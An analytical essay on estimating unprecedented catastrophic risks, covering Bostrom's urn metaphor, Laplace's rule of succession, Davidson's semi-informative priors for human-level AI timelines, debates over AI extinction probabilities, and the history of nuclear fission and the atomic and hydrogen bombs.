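Bostrom compares technological change to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is a possible idea or invention. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been shades of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball, but people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

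To illustrate a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept this secret for long, and they could hardly have banned glass and metal. Hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city. Nuclear bombs turned out to be difficult to make, but nobody could have known that before doing the physics.

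Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes by small groups or solve global problems of cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. "Devastation" here means at least the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade, so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

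Bostrom's hypothesis also assumes that policing, governance and motives stay roughly the same while technology advances. He states this assumption openly, and much of his paper is about whether people could change those features in time.

The harmless draws so far are some evidence that black balls are rare. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions, each with the same chance of being a black ball. By the one-in-ten standard that the last section applied to quiet years, the record would rule out a chance above 0.23 percent per invention. But with a chance of 0.23 percent, the next 1,000 inventions would still have a 90 percent chance of including a black ball. The calculation also applies only if later inventions are like earlier ones, and they may well be more powerful.

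Toby Ord made a similar point in an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books. He said that technology's benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks, and that life expectancy and incomes have kept rising. But he said there have been too few generations of technological progress to show what technology's once-a-century disasters look like.

Bostrom goes too far when he writes that we have "just been lucky" so far, because we needed no luck if the urn has no black balls. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis, that the urn does contain a black ball, as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis and suggests a continuum of positions between the two. The urn is useful for showing why past inventions don't guarantee that the next one is safe, but it can show only that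 a disaster is possible, not that one is coming.

### How much has to change

Someone who defends the dismissal can fairly object that these arguments would count against any prediction based on the past, because the future might always differ from it. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that experience can't prove that the future will resemble the past, since any such proof would have to assume that it does. But Hume's doubt applies to sunrises and asteroid orbits as much as to new weapons, so it gives no reason to worry about one more than another.

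Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day until the day he wrings its neck. The chicken's mistake was to treat the feedings as evidence that the farmer would keep it, not to trust experience in general. A farmer who means to eat a chicken in the autumn feeds it all summer, just as a farmer who means to keep it would, so the feedings don't change the odds between the two. If the chicken had known what farms are for, it would have had a specific reason to expect a change.

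A defender's strongest demand, then, is that anyone who thinks the past is no guide should name what has changed. Hydrologists have argued over this demand. Engineers design dams and flood defences from past river records, assuming that the pattern of river flows will stay the same, which they call stationarity. In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argued that climate change had made this assumption unfit to be the default in water planning.

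Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that people had misunderstood what stationarity means. A random process is stationary if the joint probabilities of its values at any set of times stay the same when all the times shift by an equal amount. A stationary river still floods and runs low, but the odds of each stay the same. Anybody who abandons the assumption needs a definite account of how the odds are changing, based for instance on data about how fast a river basin has urbanized. A model with changing odds has more quantities to estimate, which makes its predictions less precise, and an unreliable account of the change may also make them more biased. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, argued that one may claim a process is nonstationary only if one can predict the change in deterministic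 terms.

In *On Critiques of ‘Stationarity is Dead’*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015) accepted much of this but thought the rule was too strict. Basic thermodynamics implies that a warmer climate changes the water cycle. The change may still be too small to distinguish from natural variation in the data, yet large enough to matter over the decades a dam has to last. Planners who wait for a trend to appear in the river records may therefore miss a real one.

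Milly and colleagues have the stronger argument. It is reasonable to ask for a named feature and some reason to think it will change, but not for a timetable. In 1940 a physicist could have named the moderator and the mix of isotopes as things that people might change, without knowing whether either change would work. That would have been enough to reject "very likely true in general", but not to predict a bomb.

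A defender can also say that change brings defences. Vaccines and better detection of disease are products of the same progress that makes engineered pathogens possible. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a careful case for this. In their main model, the level of technology *A* sets the most that a society could consume, and *x* is the share of it that people consume after making sacrifices for safety. The hazard rate is proportional to

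*A*^α × *x*^β,

with β larger than both α and 1. Take α = 1 and β = 2. If technology doubles and nobody responds, the rate doubles. But if people give up 29 percent of what they could now consume, the rate returns to its old level, and they still consume 41 percent more than before. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they have reason to spend even more on safety. The hazard rate can rise at first and later fall towards zero.

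This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that technology must make the world ever more dangerous. It gives less support to the dismissal, which is about what will happen soon. A rate that rises before it falls is compatible with a few dangerous decades, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster progress may raise the risk in the short run. Their result also relies on a planner who can see the danger and spend resources to reduce it. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that a period of high risk will give way to lasting safety. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close when protective technology arrives, but he notes that there may never be such technology for nuclear weapons.

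The remaining reply is that most features of the world have no bearing on a given hazard. This is true, and it justifies many dismissals. Almost everything about human life has changed since 1900 without affecting the chance that a large asteroid will hit Earth. Astronomers can say so because they know how asteroids move, but for a hazard with no known mechanism, nobody knows which features *f* depends on. In 1900 nobody had any reason to care how well graphite absorbs neutrons, because nobody knew neutrons existed.

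## Estimating the chance of a first occurrence

A record with no occurrences can rule out high hazard rates, but people who have to make a decision usually want a single number. The observed frequency of something that has never happened is zero, which is far too low an estimate to be confident in after a short record. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered the opposite case, an event that has happened every time, in his sunrise problem. The problem is to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow, knowing nothing about the universe except that it has risen on each of the past *N* days.

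Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that before the first day every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. A run of *N* sunrises has probability *p*^*N*, so seeing one shifts weight towards high values of *p*. The weighted average of *p* is then

(*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of another sunrise at 80 percent after three sunrises and 99.9 percent after a thousand. An observer would get the same result by adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without, and calculating the share of days with a sunrise.

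Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that an event will happen on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) if it has not happened in *n* trials. If each century of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed counts as a trial, the chance of natural extinction in the next century is about 0.05 percent. This is a best estimate for anyone who accepts Laplace's assumptions, whereas the 0.12 percent figure from the same record was an upper bound.

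### Davidson's version of the rule

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Davidson applied the rule to human-level AI, which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, and who had since learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that the effort had not yet succeeded. He asked what that person should believe.

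By the end of 2020 there had been 64 years of failure. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent for the 16 years to the end of 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because the rule also implies that the Dartmouth researchers had a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and 91 percent in their first ten. Ambitious research rarely succeeds so quickly. The early figures also depend on the arbitrary choice of one year as the length of a trial. The chance for the first decade drops to 83 percent with two-year trials and rises to 99 percent with one-month trials.

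The trouble is that Laplace's observer knows nothing, while real people usually know something before the first trial. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Laplace's rule suggests that it will probably stand for about another month, but anybody who has seen other buildings expects it to last much longer. He therefore replaced the rule with a more general one that has four inputs:

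- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance given to success on the first attempt, before any failures have been counted. Laplace's value is 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes, *v*, sets how firmly someone holds that first estimate. Laplace's value is 1, for the one imaginary sunrise.
- The start date is when failures begin to count.
- The definition of a trial says what counts as one attempt, such as a year of work.

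After *n* failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(1/*f* + *n*/*v*), where *f* is the chance of success on the first trial and *v* is the number of virtual successes. If *f* is 1/100 and 100 trials have failed, the estimate falls to 1/200 with one virtual success, 1/110 with ten, and 1/1,100 with a tenth of one. Davidson found the second drop unreasonably small and the third unreasonably large, and mostly used one virtual success.

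With *v* = 1, the chance that the next trial fails is (1/*f* + *n* − 1)/(1/*f* + *n*). For *m* trials in a row, all these fractions multiply together and nearly everything cancels. The chance of at least one success within the next *m* trials is

*m*/(1/*f* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's *f* = 1/2 gives 16/(2 + 64 + 15), or 20 percent, as before.

To choose a better *f*, Davidson used reference classes, which are groups of past cases similar enough to suggest a frequency. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list left out the fields that failed, so he cautiously assumed a 25 percent chance of success within a century, which corresponds to *f* = 1/300. Inventions that transformed work and society were rare enough to suggest a value below 1/130. Well-known mathematical conjectures gave about 1/170. They had the best data of any class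 he tried, but he thought they resembled AI research the least. He settled on 1/300, treated anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 as reasonable, and called all of these arguments fairly weak.

With *f* = 1/300, the formula gives 16/(300 + 64 + 15), or about 4 percent.

### How much 64 failures change

For each first-trial probability, the table shows the formula's result for the first 16 years of a project and for the 16 years after 64 years of failure.

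| First-trial probability | Chance in the first 16 years | Chance in the next 16 years, after 64 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failures lower the high estimates sharply but the low ones only slightly. Davidson gives the example of a traveller who arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If the traveller first put the daily chance of rain at 1/2, the estimate drops to 1/12. If the first estimate was 1/50, it drops only to 1/60, because the traveller already expected the ten days to be dry.

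The argument that success is unlikely soon because researchers have been trying for a long time is therefore partly right. With one virtual success, 64 years of failure limit the chance of success in the next 16 years to 20 percent or less, however optimistic the starting point. But those failures alone cannot make the chance very low. Starting from Laplace's 1/2, it would take nearly 1,600 years of failure to bring the 16-year chance down to 1 percent. Someone who puts it at half a percent must have thought at the outset that the project would probably take about 3,000 years, or must have other evidence. Davidson says in a footnote that a very low estimate may be justified if people can measure how far away the goal is and how fast they are approaching it. The estimate would then rest on those measurements, and the fact of past failure would add little.

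The same is true of the 4 percent. If *f* is 1/300, Davidson's starting point, 64 straight failures had an 82 percent chance. If it is 1/3,000, a much more sceptical value, they had a 98 percent chance. These chances are so close that the record does little to show which value is better.

A long record of failure is strong evidence against near-term success if the goal would have been fairly easy to achieve were it possible. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent chance that the goal is impossible, and otherwise expects it to be fairly easy, with *f* = 1/10. By Davidson's calculation, 64 failures raise the chance of impossibility to 67 percent and leave a 5.9 percent chance of success by 2036. With *f* = 1/100, the chance of impossibility rises only to 29 percent, and the chance of success by 2036 is slightly higher, at 6.3 percent. With Laplace's 1/2, the chance of success by then is below 2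 percent. Someone who dismisses a risk because of past failure should therefore argue that the thing would have been quick to achieve if it were possible.

### What stays constant from trial to trial

Every version of the calculation assumes that each trial has the same chance of success. If a trial is a calendar year, then 1960, when a handful of researchers worked on AI, had the same chance as 2030 will have. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total years researchers have spent on AI, and as a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

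Tom Davidson's central estimate of the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was 4 percent when he measured past efforts in calendar years, 8 percent in researcher-years and 15 percent in computing power, though the record of failure was the same in all three cases.

The second figure, 8 percent, can be reconstructed from two growth rates. Davidson estimated that AI research effort was growing by about 11 percent a year, while American research as a whole had historically grown by 4.3 percent. At the faster rate, each year contains about two and a half times as many 1 percent increases, so the 64 years of failure count as about 159 years at the slower rate, and the 16 years ahead count as about 40. The formula gives 40/(300 + 159 + 39), or 8 percent. The extra effort adds to both the past failures and the attempts still to come, but when the starting estimate is low, the coming attempts affect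 the result more.

Computing power gave the highest figure because it was growing fastest. Davidson expected its price to fall about a hundredfold by 2036. He also averaged over two guesses, $100 million and $100 billion, for the most anyone would spend on computing for a single system by then. The record in 2020 was about $4.6 million. Part of the increase also came from giving half the weight to models with a much later start date.

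All three versions make the constancy assumption, but each applies it to a different quantity. Someone who concludes from seventy years without success that the next ten will probably be the same has chosen calendar years, usually without noticing. Davidson gave the three definitions equal weight. His overall central estimate was 8 percent, and he thought reasonable people could arrive at anything from 1 to 18 percent.

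These numbers date from 2021 and illustrate a method. As of late 2026, AI systems often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, for which OpenAI published a computer-checked proof in September 2026. The method leaves out such evidence by design. If 2026 ends without human-level AI, the calendar-year version will count 70 failed trials and have ten left, and its estimate for 2036 will drop from 4.2 to 2.6 percent, even though the technology has come much closer. Davidson lists this failure to account for progress among the framework's weaknesses, and recommends the method only as a starting point that people should then adjust.

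### Choosing what to compare it with

The best-known difficulty with such estimates is the reference-class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, which can suggest very different frequencies, and the event doesn't determine which one is right. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015, when people wondered whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so. A forecaster could have treated a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

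Davidson's choices are open to the same complaint, and he acknowledges that other people would have chosen differently. He argues that several weak comparisons together can still exclude extreme values, which is reasonable up to a point. His preferred range for *f* leads to calendar-year estimates from 1.5 to 9 percent. These estimates are too widely spread for decisions that need precision, but if a reader accepts the comparisons, they rule out both near certainty and a one-in-a-million chance.

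The start date is also a matter of judgment. With *f* = 1/300, moving it from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimate only from 4.2 to 4.8 percent. Someone could also start the count in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since the first societies, which lowers the estimate to 0.22 percent. That figure depends on counting a Bronze Age year the same as a twentieth-century one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven thousand years before 1956 counted as only about 140 to 220 modern years, and the estimate rose to about 3 percent.

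Hindsight may affect the choice as well. In a discussion of Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested that the method counts the same failures twice. People call human-level AI highly ambitious partly because 65 years of work have not produced it, and they then lower their estimate again because of those same 65 years. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop had hoped that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer. Davidson replied that the goal would have looked ambitious even then, since it meant automating nearly all labour. But he conceded that knowing the outcome might have influenced his range, which would make his estimates too low.

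With Laplace's fixed first-trial probability of 1/2, a formula like this gives a substantial probability to almost anything, including the philosopher's stone. Davidson's version gives alchemy a much earlier start date than AI, a lower first-trial probability and a much higher initial chance of being impossible. No serious scientific field is working on alchemy, and experts do not think it feasible. The estimate for AI is higher because of specific facts about AI research, not just because AI is possible.

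People who reject this kind of estimate still use reference classes. Shermer's was failed predictions of the apocalypse, which gave a success rate of zero. Unlike Davidson, he did not try others to see how much the answer would change.

### Trials that are not alike

A reader of *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a LessWrong post explaining the model, called a constant chance per trial nonsense. The reader argued that thousands of inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. By the late nineteenth century, dozens of designs worked, and a cheap, lasting bulb was close to inevitable. In this account, the chance of success is zero for a long time, then rises steeply once the prerequisites are in place. Asking for the probability of the "first trial" therefore makes no sense, because nobody can say which attempt was first,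 and its chance of success would have no bearing on that of later attempts.

Another reader replied that Thomas Edison found a workable filament by testing thousands of plant materials, and that each test was much like a lottery ticket. The first reader agreed that this described Edison's own search, but not the whole history of electric light.

The critic is right about the history, but this undermines the estimate only if people know which part of the curve they are on. Davidson tested models in which a project has to complete several independent parts before it succeeds. The chance of success in these models starts very low, rises for some decades and then slowly declines. He adjusted them so that the chance of success within the first century stayed at about 25 percent. After 64 years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next 16 years was 5.4 percent with two parts and 6.9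 percent with a hundred, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple model. The estimates remained similar because the models contain no information about how many parts are left, so only one might be left.

The estimate falls sharply if someone knows that several independent parts are still missing. Under Laplace's rule, a part that is still missing after 64 years of work has a 20 percent chance of being completed in the next 16. If two such parts are missing, the chance of completing both in that time is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. With three it is 0.8 percent. This is a much better argument for dismissing the risk than the lack of a precedent alone. But it requires knowing what is missing, and the parts must be independent, so that success with one is no evidence about the difficulty of the others. Davidson considers the independence assumption aggressive. If researchers had already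 completed 997 of 1,000 parts, the model would still treat the last three as if nothing had been learned from the rest.

### Numbers for governments

Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly to using probabilities of existential risk from AI in public policy. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail here. The first is to use past frequencies, but human extinction by AI is too unlike any past event to have a good reference class. The second is to deduce the probability from a reliable model, which astronomers have for asteroids but nobody has for technological progress and its governance. The third is personal judgment, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

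As evidence, they cite a 2022 tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 percent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while people with a strong record of forecasting other events gave a median of 0.38 percent. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 percent or more.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions does not show that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives an estimate below 1 percent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better.

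They have no objection in principle to assigning a probability to a unique event, and they support forecasts of AI milestones that are clear and matter in the real world. Their concern is legitimacy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and a guess is not one. They recommend policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

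Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, disagrees. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, she defends probabilities as a complement to other tools, such as scenario planning. She also argues that numerical forecasts make it possible to see over time who predicts AI progress well. This is a good argument for forecasting progress but a weaker one for forecasting extinction, because nobody will ever be able to check those forecasts.

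Narayanan and Kapoor make a strong case against treating 3 percent as a measurement. Their argument applies equally to the claim that the risk is one in a million. The fourth step of the dismissal, that the hazard is unlikely to arise soon, is also a probability judgment, and leaving out the number does not give it a better basis. They answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That may be a sound principle for governments, but it is about who must justify a policy and leaves the size of the risk unknown. It also gives no reason to neglect cheap precautions that restrict nobody.

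### From arrival to catastrophe

Even a perfect version of Davidson's method would only estimate when a technology will arrive. The chance that it arrives and then causes a catastrophe is

P(arrival) × P(catastrophe, given arrival).

If the first factor is 8 percent and the second is 10 percent, the product is 0.8 percent. If the second is instead one in a million, the product is 1 in 12.5 million. For the first factor, researchers can at least compare the technology's arrival with the arrival of others. The second factor depends on what the technology can do and how people respond to it, and failed attempts to build it provide no evidence about either.

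Years before a dangerous technology existed did not test it, so applying their record directly to the catastrophe can produce an estimate that is too low or too high. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal considers extrapolating from the number of deaths that AI has caused so far. The result would probably be a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe current AI and not the future technology that people worry about. Laplace's rule can produce an equally bad number in the other direction, since seventy years without extinction by AI would imply a 12 percent chance of it in the next ten.

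## What the lack of a known mechanism can show

Counts of past failures bear on the second step of the dismissal, that nothing like the hazard has happened. The first step is that no known technology could cause it. People who say this may mean any of three things:

- Nobody has thought of a mechanism.
- Somebody has described a mechanism, but nobody can build it.
- Somebody has shown that the hazard is impossible.

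Only a demonstration that the hazard is impossible justifies dismissing the risk over any period, however long. The demonstration has to cover every route to the hazard, which the experiment in Harrington's 1940 article did not. If no arrangement of matter can produce the hazard, the chance of it will always be zero. The other two claims describe what people know and can do today, so either can become false within a year.

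The lack of a known mechanism can be good evidence that a hazard is not near, even if it doesn't show that the hazard is impossible. The evidence is stronger the more likely it is that somebody would know a mechanism by now if the hazard were near. If a city were going to open a new underground line next year, residents would already have seen building sites, so the lack of any is strong evidence that no line will open then. It is much weaker evidence against a line opening in thirty years, because building might not have started yet.

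### Two horizons

Let *H* be the arrival of the hazard within some period, and *N* the fact that nobody knows a mechanism today. Bayes' rule gives the chance of *H* for someone who has taken *N* into account:

P(*H* | *N*) = P(*H*) × P(*N* | *H*) / [P(*H*) × P(*N* | *H*) + P(not *H*) × P(*N* | not *H*)].

P(*N* | *H*) is the probability that nobody knows a mechanism yet if the hazard will occur within the period, and P(*N* | not *H*) is the probability that nobody knows one yet if the hazard will not occur within the period.

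The numbers in the next two cases are illustrations and describe no actual hazard. Suppose someone starts with a 10 percent chance that a hazard will arrive within 20 years. If it is coming, there is a 40 percent chance that nobody would know a mechanism yet, because there is still plenty of time to find one. If it is not coming, that chance is 90 percent. (It is below 100 percent because people also find mechanisms for things that arrive much later.) The result is

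0.10 × 0.40 / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.04 / 0.85, or about 4.7 percent.

Now take a horizon of three years and a starting chance of 2 percent. If the hazard were that close, somebody would almost certainly know how it could happen, so the chance of no known mechanism is only 5 percent. If it is not coming, the chance is 90 percent as before. The result is

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 0.90) = 0.001 / 0.883, or about 0.1 percent.

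The lack of a known mechanism cuts the chance by about half over 20 years and by a factor of nearly 18 over three years. Together, the two results imply a risk of about 0.04 percent a year for the first three years and 0.27 percent a year for the next 17. Learning that nobody knows a mechanism should therefore make us feel much safer about the next few years but only somewhat safer about the next few decades.

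The difference comes from the lead time. Suppose the lead time is always *L* years, and that the hazard, if it comes within *T* years, is equally likely to come at any point in them. People will not know a mechanism today only if the hazard is more than *L* years away, so

P(*N* | *H*) = 1 − *L*/*T* when *L* is less than *T*, and 0 otherwise.

A lead time of 12 years gives the 40 percent in the first case. Over three years, the same lead time gives zero, but the second case uses 5 percent to allow for the occasional hazard with a much shorter lead time. The inference is therefore strong when the horizon is shorter than the usual lead time, and it weakens as the horizon extends past that point.

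Anyone who uses this argument also has to accept its other half. On the 20-year numbers, the discovery of a mechanism should raise the chance from 10 percent to

0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 40 percent.

A sceptic who finds the lack of a mechanism reassuring, but would shrug if somebody found one, is not treating it as evidence.

### What Rutherford said

Nuclear weapons are a useful test case because historians know when each step happened and what physicists thought at the time. The first bombs could not have ended humanity, but physicists went from knowing of no mechanism for such a bomb to building one within a few years.

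On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of atomic power were "moonshine". People have quoted the word as an example of an expert's misplaced confidence, but newspapers reported the rest of the sentence differently. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes the New York Times version, in which Rutherford was talking about using atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The London Times report has no such qualification, according to *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction. The website Today in Science History gives a third wording, which also lacks the qualification but in which Rutherford adds that he hopes to learn in the next few years how atoms are made.

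Rutherford was talking about an experiment that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had done in his Cambridge laboratory in 1932, when they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electron volts, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. If each proton carried a million electron volts, the experimenters put in nearly six million times as much energy as they got out. Protons and nuclei both have a positive charge and repel each other, so Rutherford had good reason to think that this method would never produce more energy than it used. But James Chadwick had discovered neutrons in the same laboratory, also in 1932. They have no charge, so the argument about protons did not apply to them.

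Rutherford may have known this. *Advent calendar #23* describes an argument by the historian John Jenkin that Rutherford saw the potential of neutrons and deliberately played down atomic energy to delay a terrible weapon for as long as possible. There is some evidence that he saw the potential. According to Badash and colleagues, Rutherford told the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence around 1930 that nuclear experiments might someday matter to the country's defence. In a lecture in January 1936, he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity with little energy.

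The evidence for deliberate concealment is weaker. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also recounts that Rutherford feared an early release of atomic energy, but he had said so at a public meeting in 1916. In a private letter in 1922, he told a friend not to be alarmed and said that he slept soundly. A man hiding his worries from the public would probably have done roughly the opposite, although Rutherford could have changed his mind by 1933. More likely, he was giving an expert's opinion of proton beams and was unsure about everything else.

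Rutherford was right that nobody could yet build a source of atomic power, which is all he said if his qualification is included. When the qualification is dropped, he seems to be saying that it was impossible, and his argument for that covered only protons. Newspaper readers could hardly have been expected to notice the difference, and the New York Herald Tribune's headline was "Atom-Powered World Absurd, Scientists Told".

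### An idea without an element

The remark bothered Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany for London that year. He realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction could sustain itself and grow. No one yet knew of a material that could support such a neutron chain reaction.

Szilard filed patent applications from the spring of 1934 and assigned the chain-reaction idea to the British Admiralty to keep it from being published. He mistakenly thought beryllium might work, and later had hopes for indium. He wanted to test the elements one by one, but British physicists were not enthusiastic. In the last days of 1938, with indium also ruled out, he wrote to the Admiralty asking to withdraw the patent.

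That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nuclei were splitting in two. Szilard, who had looked hardest for a mechanism, had given up at about the time Hahn and Strassmann found the reaction he needed. A month after his letter, he cabled the Admiralty to disregard it.

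Physicists had been splitting uranium since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's team in Rome first did it, but they thought they were making new, heavier elements. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) notes that the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that same year that the nuclei might be breaking apart. She offered no proof and had little influence. So even then, someone had thought of a mechanism, but she had not been believed.

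By Ord's count, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau thought of a neutron chain reaction in the years before the discovery of fission. Once the news was out, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. (The count of two may be slightly low. Badash and colleagues quote the notebook of John Dunning, a physicist at Columbia University, who wrote in January 1939 that he had considered such a reaction since 1932–35.)

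This matters for P(*N* | *H*). For years there were almost no ideas for a mechanism, and then a single discovery made the idea obvious to any good nuclear physicist. Ideas did not accumulate gradually as the technology got nearer, so people could not judge the distance by how many there were. Even the optimists had hoped to improve known processes, which was the wrong approach. Ernest Lawrence at Berkeley thought that getting energy from atoms was "purely a matter of marksmanship". According to Badash and colleagues, no scientist was prepared to believe that an atom could lose large pieces.

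Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that works on risks from AI. According to MIRI's summary of the study, *New report* (2015), he correctly foresaw that a chain reaction could work, that a bomb based on it could have thousands of times the force of existing bombs, and that such weapons might matter greatly in the war with Germany. His foresight achieved less than the popular story suggests. His 1934 patent neither hid the idea nor interested the military, and Grace found it unclear which of these it was meant to do.

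Szilard had more success in persuading colleagues to withhold results, until Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Its publication in 1939 led several countries to start nuclear programmes. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt that year. Their warning led to a government committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the American project to speed up later. Grace thinks Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project somewhat, though it was already far behind for other reasons.

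Szilard's warning came 11 years before the bomb, but for the first five of those years he did not know which element would work. An earlier search also might not have made the world safer, since a discovery in 1934 would have given Germany more time as well.

### From fission to the bomb

After the spring of 1939, anyone who read the journals could find a mechanism. Experiments in Paris and New York had indicated that each fission released an average of two or more neutrons, enough for a chain reaction if not too many escaped. The remaining obstacle was building a bomb. Niels Bohr said in April that separating enough of the rare isotope uranium-235 "would take the entire efforts of a country". Physicists also doubted that anyone could bring the pieces of a bomb together fast enough. Many expected that if anyone ever built a bomb, the next generation would do it.

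These were sensible objections, and better than a general feeling that the idea was absurd, because each identified a specific obstacle. In the spring of 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in Birmingham that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235, where others had assumed tons, and suggested how to assemble it. On 2 December 1942, Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor, which gave physicists confidence that the laws of nature probably allowed a bomb.

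By the time he ran Chicago Pile-1, Fermi understood the mechanism well enough to predict which movement of the control rod would start the reaction growing, and he knew how little further he could go before it ran out of control. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the radioactivity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes after he made that movement, a rise of about 16,000 times, before he shut the reactor down. People who don't know a hazard's mechanism don't know where its threshold is either, so they also lack a way to stay clear of it.

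The plutonium bomb needed a further invention, a way to crush a ball of plutonium evenly from all sides with explosives. Most people thought this was impossible, according to *The Trinity High Explosive Implosion System* (2021). The physicist Richard Tolman had proposed the method in 1942, but it attracted little interest at first. The United States tested a bomb of this kind, the first nuclear weapon, on 16 July 1945.

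The bomb took just over six and a half years from the discovery of fission. Ord divides the American effort into about half a year with no serious government involvement, three years of minor commitment and three of major commitment. The government spent more than 100 times as much in the last three years as in the three before. At its peak, the project employed about 125,000 people, but its total cost was about 0.75 percent of one year's national income, or nine days of American war spending. Bohr judged the size of the task fairly well but did not expect a government to pay for it.

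### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets its energy from fusion, in which light nuclei join together. According to *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history of a Soviet research group, Fermi suggested such a bomb to the physicist Edward Teller in 1941. An atomic bomb would go off at one end of a long tube of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. If fusion released energy faster than the tube lost it, the reaction would travel along the tube, and a longer tube would make a bigger explosion. The mechanism had been described, but nobody could build the bomb because nobody yet had an atomic bomb to ignite it.

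The United States had atomic bombs from 1945, but in 1949 it still had no workable design for a hydrogen bomb. In October of that year the General Advisory Committee, scientists who advised the government on atomic energy, wrote that "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They could not give a probability for any particular design. Another official paper from 1949, printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, also gave better than even odds and estimated that the work would probably take at least three years.

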